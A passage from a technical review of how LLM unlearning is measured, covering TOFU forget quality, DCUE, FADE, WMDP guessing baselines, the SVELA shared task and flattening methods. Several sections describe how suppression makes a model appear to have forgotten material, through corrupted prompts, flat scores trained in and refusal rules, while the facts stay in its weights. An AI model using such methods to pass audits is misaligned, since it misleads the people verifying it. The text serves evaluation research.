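In the example, t is about 0.95 and p is about 0.33. Five questions are too few to tell the two models apart, even with a gap of 0.6.

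Maini and colleagues call this p-value "forget quality" and treat a high value as strong forgetting. They showed that it can detect training on the forget set by comparing a Llama-2-7B model trained on all the authors with one trained without 10% of them. The p-value on the missing authors was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. None of the four unlearning methods they tested did well. With two authors to forget, p never rose above 0.01 for Llama-2-7B. On larger forget sets, the models that reached a high forget quality had become unusable.

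Later methods scored much higher. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 with two authors to forget. But that forget set has only 40 questions. By the formula above, p = 0.99 then corresponds to a gap of about 0.1. The same gap over 400 questions would give a p-value of about 0.04, which researchers would usually treat as evidence of a difference. A high p-value can therefore mean that the models match or that there were too few questions to detect a mismatch. Reporting S alongside p would help separate these cases.

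The truth ratio carries information about what a model learned. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) proposes testing unlearning metrics on 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports that the truth ratio separated two such groups with an AUROC of 94.7%. The truth ratio's stability score was 0.996 out of 1 when the researchers stored unlearned models at 4-bit precision, but only 0.234 when they trained the models on the forget set for one more pass. The 94.7% comes from models that either learned the material normally or were never trained on it, so it does not show how well the truth ratio identifies a model that retains the material but suppresses it.

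### Doing without a reference model

Outside small experiments, retraining is usually too expensive, so there is no reference model. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation (DCUE) to estimate what the comparison would have shown.

DCUE assumes that a developer took an open model, fine-tuned it on private data, and later unlearned part of that data. The open model has never seen the private data and is still available. It isn't a reference model, though, because it has also never seen the data the developer wants to keep. Fine-tuning on 180 fictitious authors may change a model's confidence about other fictitious authors, even ones it has never met. DCUE tries to correct for that change in four steps:

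1. **Find the tokens that carry the answer.** GPT-4o mini turns each answer into a fill-in-the-blank question and then fills the blank. From "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer", it keeps "civil" and "engineer".
2. **Record their probabilities.** The open model and the unlearned model each receive the question and the correct answer, and the evaluator notes the probability they give to each of the chosen tokens. This covers both the forget set and a validation set of similar questions that the developer never used for fine-tuning.
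3. **Correct the gap.** The evaluator computes the KS statistic between the two models on the forget set and on the validation set, then subtracts the second from the first. If the result is negative, it becomes zero.
4. **Compute a p-value.** The KS formula turns the corrected gap into a score, where a value near 1 means successful unlearning.

Suppose the gap is 0.35 on the forget set and 0.30 on the validation set. The corrected gap is 0.05, and p is about 0.70 with 400 probabilities from each model. If the forget-set gap were 0.60 instead, the corrected gap would be 0.30 and p would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

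The first step seems reliable. Miao and colleagues checked 200 extractions from each set by hand and found 97% and 96% correct, and three other language models did about as well. The step also seems to matter, since using every token of the answer instead lowered one measure of DCUE's stability from 1.0 to 0.84 on Phi-1.5B, a small open model.

The third step is harder to justify, because KS statistics do not subtract in this way. Suppose the open model's confidences on the forget set are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A reference model would be more confident, at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, because of what it learned from the retained authors. Unlearning has gone too far and left confidences of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The KS gap between the open model and the unlearned model is 0.4. If the validation set also shows a gap of 0.4, the corrected gap is zero and DCUE gives a perfect score, even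 though the gap between the reference model and the unlearned model is 0.8. DCUE can therefore miss the excessive loss of confidence that comparing with a reference model should catch.

Miao and colleagues tested the correction on TOFU, where they could train a real reference model. They compared DCUE's p-values with the true ones on 100 random validation sets of 400 questions, once with the base model in place of the unlearned model and once with the reference model. DCUE gave one clearly wrong p-value in 200 trials with Phi-1.5B and none with Llama 2 7B. But these are the two easiest cases, a model that has forgotten nothing and one that never learned the material. The test included no model whose confidence had fallen too far.

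DCUE was also more stable than TOFU's forget quality. When the researchers unlearned other data from the reference model, forget quality, which ranges from 0 to 1, changed by 0.63 on Phi-1.5B and 0.54 on Llama 2 7B, while DCUE's score didn't change. The correction makes an unchanged score more likely, because it sets any forget-set gap smaller than the validation gap to zero, which gives a p-value of 1.

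By this measure, six existing methods all failed. The best result for Llama 2 7B on the largest forget set came from a simplified version of NPO, which raised the p-value from 3.9 × 10⁻⁵¹ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴², compared with 1 for the reference model. That is an increase of about 700 million times, but by the KS formula the corrected gap shrank by only about 9%. Miao and colleagues conclude that the methods do not fully unlearn the material. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from the p-values alone whether confidence was still too high or had dropped too low.

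DCUE can't replace the missing reference model for WMDP because it requires an earlier version of the model that had not yet learned the topic. Models like Zephyr-7B learned biology in their original training, along with everything else.

### Comparing what the models write

The truth ratio and DCUE both depend on a particular wording of the correct answer. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget 1% of TOFU. They reported forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so the best possible score is 0. With paraphrased answers, the score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the unlearned model still reproduced original answers word for word, such as the titles of an author's books. When they used the original answers instead of the paraphrases, the score dropped to −31.05.

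DCUE uses the original answers, so it might have caught this failure. It could still miss the opposite failure, in which a model stops using the original wording but gives the same fact in other words. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* found that NPO can have this effect.

Cho and colleagues propose to compare everything the two models might write. Their measure, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), has each model generate answers and checks how probable they are under both models:

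FADE = average over the reference model's answers of log(p_ref / p_un) + average over the unlearned model's answers of log(p_un / p_ref)

p_ref and p_un are the probabilities that the reference model and the unlearned model assign to the same answer. FADE is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Cho and colleagues estimate it from 100 answers per question.

Suppose a reference model outputs "dermatologist" 60% of the time, "photographer" 39%, and a refusal 1%. An unlearned model that swaps the first two percentages has a FADE of about 0.18. One that refuses 98% of the time and gives each profession 1% has a FADE of about 8.3. Neither model reveals the true profession, but the second behaves much less like a model that never learned it.

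None of the five methods that Cho and colleagues tested on TOFU reduced FADE to the level between two reference models trained with different seeds. Gradient ascent, with or without a retain set, moved the model further from the reference as training went on. When asked about the father's profession, the gradient ascent model repeated the word "narratives", and the NPO model produced gibberish. Inverted Hinge Loss came close to the best possible forget quality on the largest forget set, but its model answered the same question by repeating "the". The refusal-trained model's likely answers included both a refusal and the true profession.

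FADE also rose after unlearning in image generators. For one method meant to remove Monet's style, it rose from 84 to 335, although a classifier found the style in only 1% of the resulting images. Two reference models differed by just 0.27. *TILDE* (2026) has since used FADE to evaluate another method for images.

FADE doesn't require choosing a correct answer, but it still requires a reference model. It also counts refusals as failures, which suits a developer who wants the model to behave as if it had never seen the data but not one who would accept a refusal. Even a low FADE score would not establish exact unlearning, which concerns the parameters as well as the outputs.

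### What an ignorant model scores on multiple choice

Researchers who use WMDP usually take 25% as the score of a model that knows nothing, and Gu and colleagues describe lower accuracy as stronger unlearning. But a question can have an obvious answer even for someone who has never studied the topic. Miao and colleagues give the example of a question about how a fictitious author's father influenced her works on leadership. Most people would pick the answer that he provided practical examples of leadership over the other options, which are that he discouraged her from writing, focused only on technical skills, or had no influence.

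WMDP's biology questions have similar weaknesses. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option was correct in 42% of them, and that options like "All of the above" were usually correct. The small model gemma-2b-it answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of those, it also chose the correct option in every order without the question in the prompt.

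In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report that always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options. The researchers classed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly as open to shortcuts, and put the rest in a "robust" set.

Their main experiment provides the closest thing to a reference model for WMDP. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which cut about 8% of the data from the first stage of training and 9% from the second. The weak filter used the same rule in the first stage, but in the second it removed a flagged document only if a classifier also labeled it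 hazardous.

The cloze column uses text scoring on 1,076 questions that make sense without the options.

| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Models that had seen little or nothing about the topic still scored about 40% on the full set. On cloze questions, where they couldn't compare the options, they scored close to 25%. The expected score for such a model therefore depends on the questions and the format as well as the number of options.

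The filtered models may have learned some of the topic, because the filter could have missed some documents and the models had still learned general biology. This may partly explain why they scored about 34% on the robust questions. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests does not explain their lower scores, because extra practice on such questions raised the unfiltered and weakly filtered models' scores on the robust set by about 2 points each.

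The shortcut questions also seem to test some knowledge. Filtering lowered accuracy on them by 17 to 24 points, compared with about 9 on the robust questions. One shortcut question asks what an enzyme does in influenza viruses, and a model that knows some virology could recognise the correct description without reading the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that across several benchmarks, models were much more accurate on questions they could also answer from the options alone. Removing these questions makes guessing harder but may also remove some that test facts the models know.

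These results cast doubt on some apparent successes of unlearning. RMU brought Zephyr-7B down to 28.8% on the biology questions, about 11 points below the strongly filtered model. Because the two models differ, the filtered model's score of about 40% is not an exact target for Zephyr. But Zephyr's base model was more accurate to begin with and was probably at least as good at using clues in the options. Its score of 28.8% after RMU suggests that the method also disrupted its ability to guess sensibly.

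*Deep Ignorance* makes a more direct comparison by applying circuit breaking, which like RMU changes the hidden states of text on the topic, to the unfiltered model. This produced lower multiple-choice scores than filtering did, but training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the effect, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Circuit breaking had scored lower by suppressing knowledge that the filtered models had never learned.

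A well-calibrated model that never learned the topic but scores 40% should have an average confidence of about 40%. Its confidence should be fairly high on some questions, such as those where it chooses "All of the above", and close to 25% on others. If an unlearned model gives every option about 25% on every question, its confidence is flatter than expected from a model that never learned the topic.

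*Deep Ignorance* reports accuracy, not confidence distributions, but its models are public. Someone could apply RMU or NPO to the unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered model, using MaxLogit, the answer letters' probabilities and the KS test. This would provide much of the control that the Zephyr-7B experiment lacked.

### Knowledge from outside the forget set

A model can also score above 25% because it learned the answers from documents outside the forget set. Hu and colleagues checked whether WMDP's correct answers overlapped with the documents supplied for unlearning. They counted a match if any word of at least seven letters from the answer appeared anywhere in the documents. They found matches for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers.

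Many of these matches are coincidences. Hu and colleagues examined the first five cybersecurity matches and found only one where the document contained information relevant to the question. In another, the answer mentioned a special character in a password, and the document contained the word "specially" in a passage about the memory of a phone's graphics chip. The researchers estimate that the answers to about 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions can be learned from the documents.

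This estimate is very uncertain. One relevant match out of five is statistically compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 70%. The method could also miss answers made of short words, and Hu and colleagues didn't inspect any of the biology matches. But even at the generous figure of 46.1%, more than half of the cybersecurity questions have no match.

Some questions also test knowledge that nobody would want to remove. Easley and Farquhar judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions were harmless, including one about the command for changing a file's permissions. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, started with an accuracy of 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score

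(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%

If it answered all 20 harmless questions correctly, the figure would be 37%. Neither figure accounts for clues in the options, which could raise the score further.

The right reference model therefore depends on what the developer wants to remove. It could be a model trained without the listed documents. Suppose Zephyr-7B learned 15% of the cybersecurity answers from these documents, and that without them its accuracy on those questions would drop from its usual 43.5% to 25%. Its overall accuracy would fall by less than 3 points, to about 41%. The reference could instead be a model trained without any hazardous material on the topic, as in *Deep Ignorance*, which would probably score much lower.

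RMU's 28.8% on these questions is far below the first target and may be close to the second. The second target is the relevant one for a safety developer, because a user could misuse the knowledge regardless of where the model learned it. The first is the relevant one for someone whose documents a court has ordered a company to delete. In that case, a drop to 28.8% would mean that the model had also lost a lot of knowledge that the order didn't require the company to remove.

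## Blind tests of whether logits reveal forgetting

An auditor who receives only an unlearned model cannot measure the drop in confidence from the base model or run a KS test against a reference model. SVELA (Selective Verification of Erasure from LLM Answers) tested what an auditor can learn in that position. Teams competed on common data in this shared task, which was part of EVALITA 2026, a campaign for evaluating Italian language technology. The best entry did slightly better than guessing, and the entry that relied on logits alone did slightly worse.

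### The task

In *SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026), entrants had to sort facts into three classes: retained, forgotten (learned and then unlearned) and never learned. The facts came from a dataset that *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) built from computer-written biographies of fictional actors and film directors. Each biography contains 20 facts, such as a birthplace, a first role or a phone number, with one question about each. SVELA used 800 of these people, 200 each in Italian, Spanish, French and German. Of the facts, 64% were retained, 16% forgotten and 20% never learned.

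The organisers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the facts, then applied one of five unlearning methods:

- fine-tuning on the retain set alone
- gradient ascent on the forget set
- gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set
- KL minimisation, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set
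- preference optimization, a form of refusal training

The organisers ran entrants' code on models whose unlearning method they had not disclosed. For each task, entrants had 912 labelled questions for training a classifier, but not the correct answers. None of the people in the test questions appeared in the training questions.

In the entity-level task, all the facts about a person belonged to the same class. In the single-fact task, a model might have unlearned an actor's phone number but retained facts about the actor's career.

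The organisers scored entries by macro-F1. For one class, F1 is

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (times the system used the label + true members of the class)

If a system labels 100 questions as forgotten, 40 of them correctly, and 100 questions really are forgotten, the F1 score for that class is 80/200, or 0.4. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three classes' F1 scores, so the small forgotten class counts as much as the large retained one.

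### What guessing would score

Suppose an entrant ignores the model and assigns the three labels at random in the proportions 64:16:20. Of 1,000 questions, 160 are forgotten, and the entrant labels about 160 as forgotten. About 16% of those labels, or 25.6, are correct, so F1 is 51.2/320, or 0.16. This equals the class's share of the questions, and the same holds for the other two classes:

macro-F1 = (0.64 + 0.16 + 0.20) / 3 ≈ 0.333

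The class shares add up to one, so guessing each class in proportion to its share gives an expected macro-F1 of one third, whatever the shares are. No other guessing rates have a higher expected score. Labelling everything as retained gives an F1 of 0.78 for that class and zero for the other two, so the macro-F1 is 0.26.

The test split had nearly the same class proportions as the full dataset. It contained 4,416 questions. The per-class accuracies for the entity-level task in *priyam_saha17 at SVELA* (Saha, 2026) are consistent with 2,832 retained (64.1%), 720 forgotten (16.3%) and 864 never learned (19.6%). An entrant who guessed each class as often as it appeared in the labelled training questions would also expect a score of 0.333. If each guess were independent, the score on one model would have a standard deviation of about 0.007.

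### The systems

The organisers' baseline has the model write 40 tokens in reply to each question, always choosing the most likely next token. At each token, it averages the logits over the whole vocabulary, which gives 40 numbers per question. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, then predicts the class from those numbers. For the entity-level task, each person is assigned the class predicted for most of their questions.

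In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli kept the 40 averages but added better descriptions of the logits. At each token, their system records the logits' spread, their extremes (which include MaxLogit) and the entropy of the output. It takes the mean and maximum of each over the whole reply and passes these to a standard classifier. For the entity-level task, it averages the features over all the questions about a person.

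The other three entries also used signals from inside the network. Saha combined final-layer hidden states with entropy and the gap between the top two logits. *MALTO at SVELA* (Munis, Sabato and colleagues) combined logit features with measures of attention (how the model weighs earlier tokens) and of changes in hidden states between layers. Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero (2026) used hidden states from the last four layers in *Ita-Lib at SVELA* and entered only the entity-level task.

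The table gives each system's average macro-F1 over the five unlearning methods.

| System | Entity level, 1B | Entity level, 3B | Single facts, 1B | Single facts, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha | 0.343 | 0.356 | 0.335 | 0.334 |
| MALTO | 0.336 | 0.353 | 0.323 | 0.332 |
| Ita-Lib | 0.318 | 0.311 | – | – |
| Eraserhead | 0.318 | 0.328 | 0.288 | 0.284 |
| Baseline | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.265 | 0.271 |
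| Guessing at class rates | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Always "retained" | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.260 |

Saha's entity-level system probably did better than chance on the 3B models. When it labelled a question as forgotten, it was right about 23% of the time, compared with 16% for guessing. When it labelled a question as retained, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 64%.

### Did the logits carry any signal?

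The baseline scored low because it labelled almost everything as retained, so a score below 0.333 does not mean that a system's features were worse than useless. Yassine and colleagues give the baseline's overall accuracy on the 1B entity-level task as 62.4%, slightly less than the 64.1% it would have reached by labelling everything as retained.

Eraserhead also appears to have learned little from the logits. On the 1B entity-level task, its average F1 was 0.70 for retained facts, 0.08 for forgotten ones and 0.17 for never-learned ones. Randomly labelling 78% of the questions as retained, 6% as forgotten and 16% as never learned, without using the models, would give expected scores of 0.70, 0.09 and 0.18. Eraserhead's macro-F1 varied widely across the five methods, with a standard deviation of 0.037, so it may have beaten chance on some of them.

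Berta and Cerquitelli conclude that confidence patterns are a useful signal for checking unlearning. Their evidence is that Eraserhead's macro-F1 beat the baseline's in all four comparisons, by 0.013 to 0.043. But much of that gain could come from predicting the two rarer labels more often, which raises macro-F1 even when the labels are assigned at random.

During development, Munis and colleagues tested a more standard set of confidence measures by training a classifier on only the entropy, the top probability and the gap between the top two probabilities. No person appeared in both the training and validation questions. Entity-level macro-F1 across the five methods averaged 0.267 for the 1B models and 0.322 for the 3B models. The validation set had only about 91 questions, so scores from guessing would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. The highest of their 20 results with these features,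 0.421 for the 3B model with preference optimization, could easily be luck.

### Crude features

The baseline's main feature, the average logit, discards most of the information about confidence. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, raising one logit by 10 could make an unlikely token almost certain, but would raise the average by only 0.0001. The average changes most when all the logits shift by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The organisers call the baseline intentionally naive, and its failure is weak evidence about logits in general.

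Eraserhead's features avoid this problem, but they still pool the whole reply. A typical reply in FAME is "Monica Hughes was born on 1987-03-21", where the name comes from the question and the next few words follow from the question's form. Only the date shows whether the model can recall the fact. A model that never learned it can write the same sentence with an invented date, and will probably assign just as high a probability to every word before the date.

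SVELA's entrants were also handicapped because they lacked the correct answers. In *FAME*, Savelli and colleagues ran a membership inference attack, which tests whether particular data was in a model's training set. After entity-level unlearning, the attack scored between 0.85 and 0.90 on the five 3B models, compared with 0.51 on the reference model. Such attacks commonly use the model's prediction error on the text, which an evaluator can compute only with the correct answer. The models' probabilities therefore probably contained much more information about what the models had learned than SVELA's entrants could extract from the questions alone.

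### Were the forgotten facts forgotten?

SVELA's labels record which facts the organisers tried to remove, but some attempts had almost no effect. *FAME* describes the models and measures how closely their answers match the correct ones using SacreBLEU, a word-overlap score from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for entity-level unlearning.

| Model | 1B, retained | 1B, forgotten | 3B, retained | 3B, forgotten |
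|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80.5 | 79.5 | 49.8 | 49.2 |
| Reference model | 86.3 | 29.2 | 53.5 | 29.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.5 | 81.7 | 51.4 | 43.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.3 | 34.7 | 50.1 | 49.7 |
| Gradient difference | 91.1 | 63.8 | 50.3 | 40.4 |
| KL minimisation | 75.2 | 38.1 | 49.3 | 40.8 |
| Preference optimization | 92.3 | 0.1 | 50.4 | 32.4 |

The reference model scores 29 on facts it never saw because a wrong answer still repeats the name and the wording of the question. Gradient ascent left the 3B model's answers on the forget set as accurate as before, and fine-tuning did the same for the 1B model. In the 1B model, gradient ascent damaged retained and forgotten answers almost equally. A perfect test of knowledge would therefore label many of the "forgotten" facts as retained, and SVELA would count those labels as errors.

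This problem was worse in the single-fact task. In four of the five 1B models, the scores for forgotten and retained facts were within 2 points of each other. That may help explain why every system entered in both tasks did worse on single facts.

Weak unlearning can't account for the whole result, though. If unlearning had no effect, a system that could perfectly tell known facts from unknown ones would identify every never-learned fact, for an F1 of 1. It would have to guess which known facts were meant to be forgotten, and guessing in the right proportions (80% retained, 20% forgotten) would give an F1 of 0.8 for retained facts and 0.2 for forgotten ones. Its macro-F1 would be 0.667. It would get the same score if unlearning were perfect, because it would then identify every retained fact and have to guess only between forgotten and never-learned ones. The best entry scored only 0.356,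 so even the best system was poor at telling known facts from unknown ones.

The 1B model with preference optimization is a particularly clear case in which the systems failed to detect a difference that was visible in the text. Its score of 0.1 on forgotten facts reflects refusals, but it scored 19.7 on people it had never seen, which suggests that it usually still tried to answer questions about them. Anyone reading the replies could probably have picked out many of the forgotten facts. Yet F1 for the forgotten class on this model was 0.10 for Ita-Lib, 0.18 for Saha and 0.20 for MALTO, compared with 0.16 for guessing.

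Some of the classifiers may have learned to recognise names instead of signs of knowledge, so a test that appears to detect forgetting can fail on new people. Saha's system reached a nearly perfect F1 in entity-level validation, but Saha had split the questions at random, so the same person could appear in both training and validation. On new people, it scored about 0.35. Munis and colleagues' classifier also performed much worse when they kept the people in training and validation separate during development.

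### The organisers' conclusions and a better trial

The organisers conclude that reliable verification remains an open problem, and the scores support that. F1 was much higher for retained facts than for the other two classes, mostly because retained facts are so common. The organisers conclude from this gap that retained facts are comparatively easy to identify, but in the entity-level task the four entries averaged between 0.65 and 0.70 F1 on that class, where guessing gives 0.64 and labelling everything as retained gives 0.78.

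They suggest that forgotten and never-learned facts are hard to separate because unlearning makes a model's answers about both look alike. This may be true, but a system that confused only those two classes could still have scored 0.667.

A better trial would include the original model, before unlearning, and the reference model among the hidden models, since *FAME* already provides both. A sound test should find no difference between the forget set and the retain set in the original model, or between the forget set and never-learned facts in the reference model. The organisers could also check whether each model still gives each fact, and score entrants separately on whether the model knows the fact and whether someone tried to remove it. Reporting AUROC for each pair of classes would stop an entry from gaining or losing points just by changing how often it uses each label.

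A fair test of logits would give entrants the correct answers, so they could measure confidence on the date or place name instead of the whole reply. It should also include models unlearned with RMU and NPO. SVELA used neither method, so its results do not show whether an auditor could recognise the lower MaxLogit that Dang and colleagues found after RMU, or the flat letter scores that Fan and colleagues found after NPO.

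## Low confidence produced by design

RMU lowers a model's confidence as a side effect of moving its hidden states. Other systems produce flat scores on purpose, by training the model to give them or by altering prompts before the model processes them. Flat scores from these systems mostly show that the method works as its developers intended, and are weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### Two ways to train for flat scores

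*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* introduces DF-MCQ (distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions), which makes a model forget a person by training it to give every option the same probability. The base model first writes 20 passages about the person, which then serve as material for 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Nobody has to supply the correct answers, because the training target is the same for every question. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the model's probabilities p and a flat distribution u over C options:

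KL(p ‖ u) = sum over the options of p(c) · log(p(c) / (1/C)) = log C − entropy of p

Lowering this loss is the same as raising the entropy. In the photosynthesis example, the loss is 2 − 0.97 = 1.03 bits, and it reaches zero when each option has a 25% probability. A second KL term keeps the model's answers about other people close to the base model's.

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, flatten the scores over the whole vocabulary instead. At each token of a forget-set answer, their loss is

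(largest logit − average logit)²

Training minimises the average of this loss while keeping the prediction error on the retain set below a fixed limit, slightly above the base model's error. The weight on the retain set rises when the error exceeds the limit and falls when the error is below it, to zero if necessary.

One reason to use logits instead of entropy is speed. Suppose one token's logit is 1 higher than the equal logits of 100,000 other tokens. The gradient that pushes this logit down is about 2 for the squared loss, but only about 0.00002 for a loss that compares the probabilities with a flat distribution. Both gradients vanish when the logits are equal, but the second becomes tiny long before then.

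### What the logit margin guarantees

The gap between the largest and the average logit, called the logit margin, limits the maximum softmax probability. (It is different from the margin between the top two options.) Let m be the largest logit, V the number of tokens and δ the logit margin. Since all V logits average m − δ, the V − 1 others must be lower than m by Vδ/(V − 1) on average. The top token's probability is

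p_max = 1 / (1 + sum over the other tokens of e^(z − m))

where z is each token's logit. The exponential function curves upward, so the average of e^(z − m) is at least e raised to the average of z − m. This gives

p_max ≤ 1 / (1 + (V − 1) · e^(−Vδ/(V − 1)))

The logits 20, 18, 17 and 17 average 18, so the top logit is 2 above the average. This margin limits the top probability to 83%, and the actual top probability is 81%. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limit is about 0.003% for a margin of 1, 18% for a margin of 10, and 97% for a margin of 15.

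The bound holds for any list of logits, whatever knowledge the model contains. Dividing the four logits by 100 gives 0.20, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17, with a margin of only 0.02. Option A's probability falls to 25.5%, but A still ranks first because changing only the scale preserves the order.

On TOFU, the method flattened more than forgetting required. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B when 10% of the authors were to be forgotten. "Forget success" combines a low probability for the original answer, little word overlap with it, and the truth ratio. A language model rated fluency from 0 to 10.

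| Model | Forget success | Utility on other questions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.013 | 0.628 | 9.9 |
| Reference model | 0.693 | 0.649 | 9.8 |
| NPO | 0.739 | 0.652 | 9.4 |
| RMU | 0.900 | 0.657 | 8.0 |
| Logit-margin flattening | 0.960 | 0.725 | 7.7 |

The reference model never learned about the forgotten authors but still wrote fluently, so a forget success of 0.960 is a departure from its behaviour, even though it counts as an improvement on the metric. Entesari and colleagues attribute the unlearned model's lower fluency to successful forgetting, since it no longer makes coherent predictions about those authors.

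The method did less well on news articles. With Llama 2 7B, word overlap with the forgotten material fell from 0.610 to 0.290, close to the reference model's 0.250, but overlap on retained material also fell, from 0.555 to 0.397. Entesari and colleagues did not test whether further training or jailbreaks could restore the forgotten material.

### The case that flattening removes knowledge

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* argues that DF-MCQ removes knowledge, while many other methods only obscure it. The paper represents knowledge as a network of facts joined by links, such as the one from the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach to his birthplace, Rantzau. Obfuscation adds links to false birthplaces and leaves the true one in place. It moves probability to a limited set of wrong answers, so the model remains less uncertain than one that never learned the fact, and a question that rules out the wrong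 answers may still recover the right one. DF-MCQ instead flattens the probabilities so that no answer is favored. The researchers contend that the easiest way for a model to learn this is to drop the true link.

The table compares DF-MCQ with WHP+, a method that trains the model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over five pairs of people. The multiple-choice questions had five options, so guessing would score 20%, and the maximum entropy, using natural logarithms, is 1.61.

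| Measure | Base model | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on open questions | 0% | 9% | 93% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 74% | 37% | 19% |
| Multiple-choice entropy | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| "Yes" when a question names the true answer | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| "Yes" when it names a false answer (two sets) | 30% and 48% | 100% and 100% | 58% and 66% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy on related retained facts | 77% | 73% | 63% |

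The multiple-choice results support the claim that WHP+ leaves knowledge in the model. For one pair of people, the WHP+ model picked the right option 72% of the time, although it usually gave wrong answers to open questions. The DF-MCQ model's accuracy was between 13% and 26% for every pair.

The entropy of 1.61 adds much less evidence, because DF-MCQ trains the model to produce it. It does show that the flattening carried over to new questions about the same people. The refusals are more interesting, since training used only questions answered with a letter and included no refusals. But the researchers adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write a passage about the person, so they had partly selected for refusal before they measured it.

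The yes-or-no results do not support the paper's suggestion that DF-MCQ removed more knowledge than WHP+. The WHP+ model said "yes" to every question about the person, true or false, so its answers did not show whether it could tell them apart. The paper nevertheless treats its 100% on true answers as a failure to forget. The DF-MCQ model said "yes" 12 to 20 points more often for true answers than for false ones, or 3 to 8 points more often with a different set of false answers. Only 23 questions had true answers, so these differences could easily be chance.

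A model could learn to give all the answer letters equal scores whenever it recognises the name, without losing any facts. This seems at least as easy as deleting hundreds of separate facts. The tests cannot rule it out, because they only examine the model's outputs and do not include further training to recover the facts.

A perfectly flat distribution may not meet the paper's own definition of unlearning, which requires the model to be as uncertain as one trained without the fact. The researchers note that such a model could still guess a person's birthplace from their name, since names can suggest nationalities.

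### Systems that leave the weights unchanged

In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a system that makes a model appear to have forgotten a topic without changing its weights. A separate, much smaller model checks whether each prompt concerns that topic. If it does, the system corrupts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens at the model's input. Adding random noise to the first number in each list is enough. Other prompts pass through unaltered.

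The system chooses the strength of the noise by trying slightly more and slightly less, then moving in whichever direction brings the score closer to its target. The target can be 25% for four-option questions. Liu and colleagues tuned the strength for Zephyr-7B on 100 invented questions and reused it for all the other models.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
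|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.2% → 24.7% | 48.3% → 26.5% | 43.1% → 24.4% | 58.9% → 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat (236B) | 76.5% → 23.2% | 57.4% → 27.0% | 48.9% → 23.8% | 74.7% → 74.7% |

The intended standard is stricter than low accuracy. Liu and colleagues also train a linear classifier to predict the correct option from the model's output logits, training on half the questions and testing on the other half. This probe could detect knowledge that accuracy misses, for instance if the correct option regularly ranked second. Successful unlearning should reduce the probe's accuracy to 25% too. Corrupted prompts can in principle meet this standard because the noise is added before the model processes the question. If the noise destroys enough of the question, the logits cannot depend on the right answer, even if the model could answer the original question.

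A model given corrupted prompts can even pass a comparison with a reference model. One version of the system sets some of the numbers in each embedding to zero. When the task was to forget 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, this version gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a forget quality of 0.99, which corresponds to a KS statistic of about 0.03 over 400 questions. The result depended on the type of corruption, and some versions with untuned random noise scored below 0.01. With the best versions, the model's truth ratios had nearly the same distribution as those of a model that had never seen those authors, even though every fact about them remained in the first model's weights.

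*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) controls the model with written rules. The system groups the forget-set examples by topic and has a language model write one refusal rule for each group, such as one against requests for detailed instructions on making hazardous agents. When a new question resembles one of the groups, the model checks it against the most relevant rules. The check can happen before the model answers, or in the same step, with the rules in the system prompt.

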